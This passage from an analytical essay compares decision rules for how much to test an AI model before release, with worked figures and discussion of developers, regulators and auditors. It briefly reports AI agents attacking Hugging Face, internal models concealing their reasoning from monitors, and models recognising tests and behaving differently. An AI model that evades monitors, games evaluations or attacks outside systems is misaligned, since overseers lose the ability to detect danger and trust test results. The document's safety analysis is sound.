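In the first column, the developer needs to reduce the miss rate to about one in 5,000 under expected loss, one in 10,000 under minimax regret and one in 11,200 under precaution. At a q of 5%, halving the miss rate takes only about 14 more attempts, so a twofold difference in the target hardly changes the testing programme.

The choice between them also makes little difference. Anunrojwong, Balseiro and Besbes (2024), in *The Best of Many Robustness Criteria in Decision Making*, ask how well a decision made under one rule performs under another. By expected value, running 182 attempts instead of 167 loses about 0.0005. By regret, running 167 instead of 180 raises the largest regret from about 0.12 to 0.21, still far below the regret of 1 from holding the model.

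The rules agree partly because of the tolerances chosen for the example. With a threshold of one in 100 million, the developer would need 272 attempts instead of 182. But the additional attempts would cost only 0.009, so the developer could adopt the stricter threshold without much argument.

At L = 1,000,000, precaution gives a much worse result than the others because its threshold does not depend on L. After 182 clean attempts, the expected loss from a missed danger is about 0.88, almost as large as the expected benefit of 0.891. After subtracting the cost of the attempts, the programme is worth about −0.01, compared with 0.86 for 301 attempts.

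### Why they part when it is not

In the last column, 99% of dangerous models are as easy to detect as before, but the rules still lead to opposite decisions because the developer weighs the remaining 1% differently under each. The chance that the model is both dangerous and undetectable is one in 10,000. Under the expected-loss rule, this adds 0.1 to the expected loss at L = 1,000, which the developer can accept. Under precaution, the developer has to hold the model because this chance is a hundred times the threshold. Under minimax regret, the developer acts as if the chance were about one in 1,000, whatever the evidence.

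Economists who study the choice of medical treatments call this kind of problem partial identification, meaning that no amount of data could settle the question. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) proves that every decision rule is admissible in the problems it covers, which means that no other rule does at least as well in every possible state and better in some. Someone who wants to rule out a decision in the last column therefore has to argue about the weights, because repeating the test can't show which weight is right.

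The disagreement shrinks again when the loss exceeds about 8,700 times B, since the developer following expected loss then also holds the model. At L = 1,000,000, robust satisficing gives no guidance, because testing, releasing and holding all miss the goal of 0.25 at all four values of p.

When q is unknown, the decision depends on how low the developer thinks q could be. If outside evidence showed that q was at least 1%, a developer following minimax regret would run 917 attempts and release the model if all were clean. Under robust satisficing, adding 0.1% to the list of possible q values raises the number of attempts from 526 to about 3,550.

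Safeguards would change several of these answers. A developer following expected loss would do better to release the model with the safeguards described earlier and no testing than to rely on tests alone. A developer following minimax regret would still narrowly prefer to hold the model, because if it is dangerous, the safeguards' own loss of 0.05 and the remaining loss of 1 give a regret of 1.05.

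### What each rule requires of its users

A rule is usable if people can supply its inputs, it allows them to stop testing and release a model, outsiders can check the result, and an interested party can't easily get the answer it wants.

| Rule | Inputs | Can the developer ever release? | What an outsider can check | Easiest way to steer it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | p, L, B, c, q and the undetectable share | Yes, unless the loss or the undetectable share is too large | Test results and arithmetic, but p and L only as judgements | Claim a high q |
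| Maximin | The worst outcome of each option | Not while holding is safe | Whether holding is safe | Claim that holding is dangerous too |
| Minimax regret | L relative to B, q, a tolerance and a list of states | Yes, if the test can find every listed danger | The miss rate, and whether the list is complete | Leave the undetectable danger off the list |
| Precaution | p, q and a threshold | Yes, if the test can find nearly every danger | Test results and the threshold, but p only as a judgement | Raise the threshold, or divide the risk into small parts |
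| Robust satisficing | A goal and a list of possible values | Nearly always, with a suitable goal | The whole calculation, by running it again with other values | Choose the goal and the list |

*Analyzing Different Decision Making Methods for Situations with Deep Uncertainty* (Zhang and MacKenzie, 2017) associates expected utility with high confidence in the probabilities and describes robust decision making as less sensitive to the estimated probability. The table is consistent with that, but the developer using robust satisficing has replaced one difficult input with two others.

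Overstating q raises the remaining expected loss much more than understating L, which is what critics of the expected-loss calculation usually worry about. A developer that reports a tenth of the true L stops after 122 attempts instead of 167, and the remaining expected loss rises from 0.002 to 0.02. A developer that claims a q of 10% would stop after 88 attempts, and if q were really 1%, the remaining expected loss would be about 4, four times the benefit of release.

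The choice of bounds can change what minimax regret recommends, as can the choice of which states to list. *How Much to Experiment?* (Kawato and Sakaguchi, 2026) studies organisations that try two options on part of a population and then give everyone else the one that did better. It shows that minimax regret gives no guidance on the trial's size unless someone first limits how large the difference between the options and the variation in outcomes could be. In one example with 500 people, the best trial has 100 participants if the difference is at most 1, and 24 if it is at most 10.

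They propose ruling out trial sizes instead of choosing one. Under their assumptions, no trial of two options should include more than a third of the population, whatever the true difference between the options. The running example has a similar but cruder limit, because 10,000 attempts would use up the whole benefit of release.

A developer can also bias a result by choosing when to stop testing. An ordinary confidence limit is valid when the number of tests is fixed in advance, but not when the developer checks it after every test and stops once it looks good. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives a limit on the chance that the next session will reveal a kind of failure nobody has seen before, and this limit stays valid however often the developer checks it.

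The method was tested on records of real coding sessions with AI agents, with the failures sorted into 538 kinds. On average, it took 3,045 sessions to show with 95% confidence that this chance was below 10%. When a cheaper, less reliable labeller judged most of the sessions, the method needed only 896 labels that could be treated as correct, but the number of sessions rose to 8,943. The guarantee also depends on how the developer defines a failure and decides whether two failures are the same kind.

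### How a developer, a regulator and an outside evaluator would see them

A developer would probably prefer expected loss, since it leads to release in every column of the first table and lets the developer supply p and L. Under minimax regret, the developer would not have to publish a probability that its own product is dangerous. Maximin would stop it from releasing anything. Robust satisficing could help if the developer's staff disagreed about p, but it would give them no reason to choose 102 attempts over 5,000.

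In practice, developers' policies look more like precaution. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review at each stage, from training to public release, in which the company judges whether its combined protections are sufficient for the model's abilities and access. OpenAI writes that it holds back models such as GPT-6.1 Astra when it needs more time to meet its standards. A presumption of danger is workable for developers if they can rebut it with safeguards as well as tests.

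A regulator has to worry about developers who know more than it does. In *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025) model a company that uses private beliefs about its product to decide whether to seek approval, and a regulator that anticipates this when setting the standard of evidence. In the running example, suppose a developer knows that its model is dangerous, would gain 1 from releasing it and would bear none of the loss. If the regulator requires 91 or fewer attempts at the developer's expense, the chance of passing is worth more than the tests cost. If it requires 92 or more, the developer has no reason to apply.

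All the programmes in the first column are long enough to deter such a developer. But a developer who knew that the tests could never catch its model would apply anyway.

The regulator would therefore have reason to favor a standard fixed in advance, such as the miss rate under minimax regret or the threshold under precaution. Expected loss would suit the regulator only if the calculation used the public's loss, and maximin would amount to a ban. Robust satisficing would make a poor legal standard because a company could choose a list of futures that its plan survives, but the regulator might use the method to look for weaknesses in a company's plan.

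California's frontier AI law, SB 53, leaves much of the decision about how much to test to the companies. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that companies design and disclose their own ways of managing risk, while government bodies check their claims. This is partly meant to collect evidence, because acting too early could entrench bad policies and acting too late could leave the public exposed.

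Outside evaluators can count attempts and estimate a miss rate, but they have no special knowledge of p or L. Their task is clearest under minimax regret, where they decide whether the miss rate is below one in 10,000 for every danger on the list. Under expected loss or precaution, they could certify the test results but would have to take p from someone else. Under robust satisficing, they could rerun the developer's calculation with values the developer left out. Under maximin, they would have no test to evaluate.

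They would also need better records. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* provides a reporting template that covers the number of independent trials, the number of harmful results, how strongly results correlate across similar prompts, and the detection rate on a model known to have the dangerous ability. Its author, Bandana Kaur, reviewed nine public disclosures and found only one result reported with exact counts of both harmful outputs and trials.

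Similar prompts provide overlapping information. If prompts come in groups of 25 with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, a standard correction in the paper makes the 167 attempts equivalent to roughly 49 independent ones. That would reduce the programme's net value from 0.87 to about 0.07.

People who disagree about which rule to use mostly disagree about whether the loss has a limit, whether anyone can measure how well tests detect the danger, whether holding the model is safe, and who should set the tolerance.

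### Whether the loss has a limit

Li, Hays and colleagues point out that sampling can't put an upper limit on the expected harm from unseen failures if an event too rare to detect could do unlimited harm. Anyone who believes that a particular model could do unlimited harm should hold it back, whatever the tests show.

For people who accept some limit on how bad an outcome can be, the exact limit matters little when the test can find every danger and q is known. If 1% of dangers are undetectable, all that matters is whether L is above or below about 8,700 times B. Detailed scenarios like those Carpenter and colleagues propose could help settle this dispute if they showed that the worst plausible harm from a model was clearly above or below that threshold. They would not persuade someone who thinks human extinction is infinitely bad, because that is a disagreement about values.

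### Whether anyone can measure detection

Evidence could do more to resolve this dispute than the others. A laboratory could build a model known to have the dangerous ability and run the test on it. Kaur calls this a positive control. If the test detected the ability on 10 of 200 attempts, the 95% interval for q would run from about 2.4% to 9%, and the measurement would cost only 0.02. Even if q were 2.4%, the programme of 167 attempts would be worth about 0.70.

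If outside testers repeated this with several reference models and got similar rates, supporters of minimax regret and precaution would have less reason to treat q as unknown. If the rates were below about 1.4%, supporters of expected loss should no longer release the model after 167 attempts. A model that recognises tests could still behave differently from a reference model, and Kaur accepts that the result would then overstate how well the test works.

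Measuring the undetectable share is much harder. Testers would need many different models with hidden dangers, and would have to look for the dangers without knowing which models had them. By the rule of three, they would have to find the danger in all of 300 such models to show with 95% confidence that the share was below 1%. To show that it was below one in 10,000, the limit that a regret of 0.1 requires at L = 1,000, they would have to do so in all of about 30,000. Even then, the result would apply only to dangers like the ones somebody had thought to build.

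### Whether holding is safe

Every "hold" in the first table assumes that an unreleased model does no harm, but OpenAI's experience counts against this. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, the company concluded that it should not rely on isolated test environments alone. It now monitors every internal use of a model that can operate tools. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* cites an Axios report that some advanced internal models have shown signs of concealing their reasoning from the people monitoring them.

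Holding can still be the better choice if it carries some risk, as long as it is less dangerous than release. Suppose L is 1,000,000, 1% of dangerous models are undetectable, and releasing the model would remove any risk that comes from holding it. The developer should then hold unless holding has more than about a 1 in 9,000 chance of causing the catastrophe.

A full count of incidents involving unreleased models, along with the hours those models ran, would help show which side of that figure a developer is on. So would evidence of what rivals do when a company holds a model back. If a competitor releases an equally capable model within weeks of OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, holding Astra back will have added less safety than supporters of maximin and precaution assume. If competitors also wait, the argument for releasing first becomes weaker.

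### Who sets the tolerance

Each rule contains at least one number that no experiment can supply, such as the regret of 0.1B, the threshold of one in a million or the goal of 0.25. Medical researchers can follow Manski and use the smallest difference between treatments that matters in practice, but AI testers have no agreed equivalent.

AI companies currently decide for themselves how much risk is tolerable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer a score of 4% for setting a risk tolerance, because its framework ruled out "severe harm" without defining it. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that without a tolerance accepted by society, AI developers can adopt the language of safety engineering while using thresholds that nobody can verify. The Business Times opinion article *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying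 us* claims that nine of the 12 leading AI companies set thresholds and then moved them as competition increased.

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) recommends that regulators set the tolerance through a democratic process, as they do in other dangerous industries, and eventually express it as probability times severity. This would fix the precaution row. If the regulator tolerated an expected loss of 0.001B, the developer would need 180 attempts at L = 1,000 and 315 at L = 1,000,000, the same as under minimax regret. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends including a wider range of interested groups in the decision and adding a margin for errors in the estimates.

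American policy has left the question open. In September 2026, six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and independent audits. It creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, which views the accord favourably, notes that the companies may choose their own auditors, who don't need a government licence. The institute's later article *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* objects that there is no threshold for when a company has broken its promises.

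Evidence can help settle this dispute only indirectly. The case for letting companies choose would be stronger if they had a record of keeping to their published thresholds when a rival was ahead, and the case for a regulator would be stronger if auditors had a record of approving models that later caused harm. Someone would still have to decide how much risk the public should accept in return for the benefits of release. The developer has the weakest claim to decide this alone, because it receives much of the benefit and bears little of the loss.
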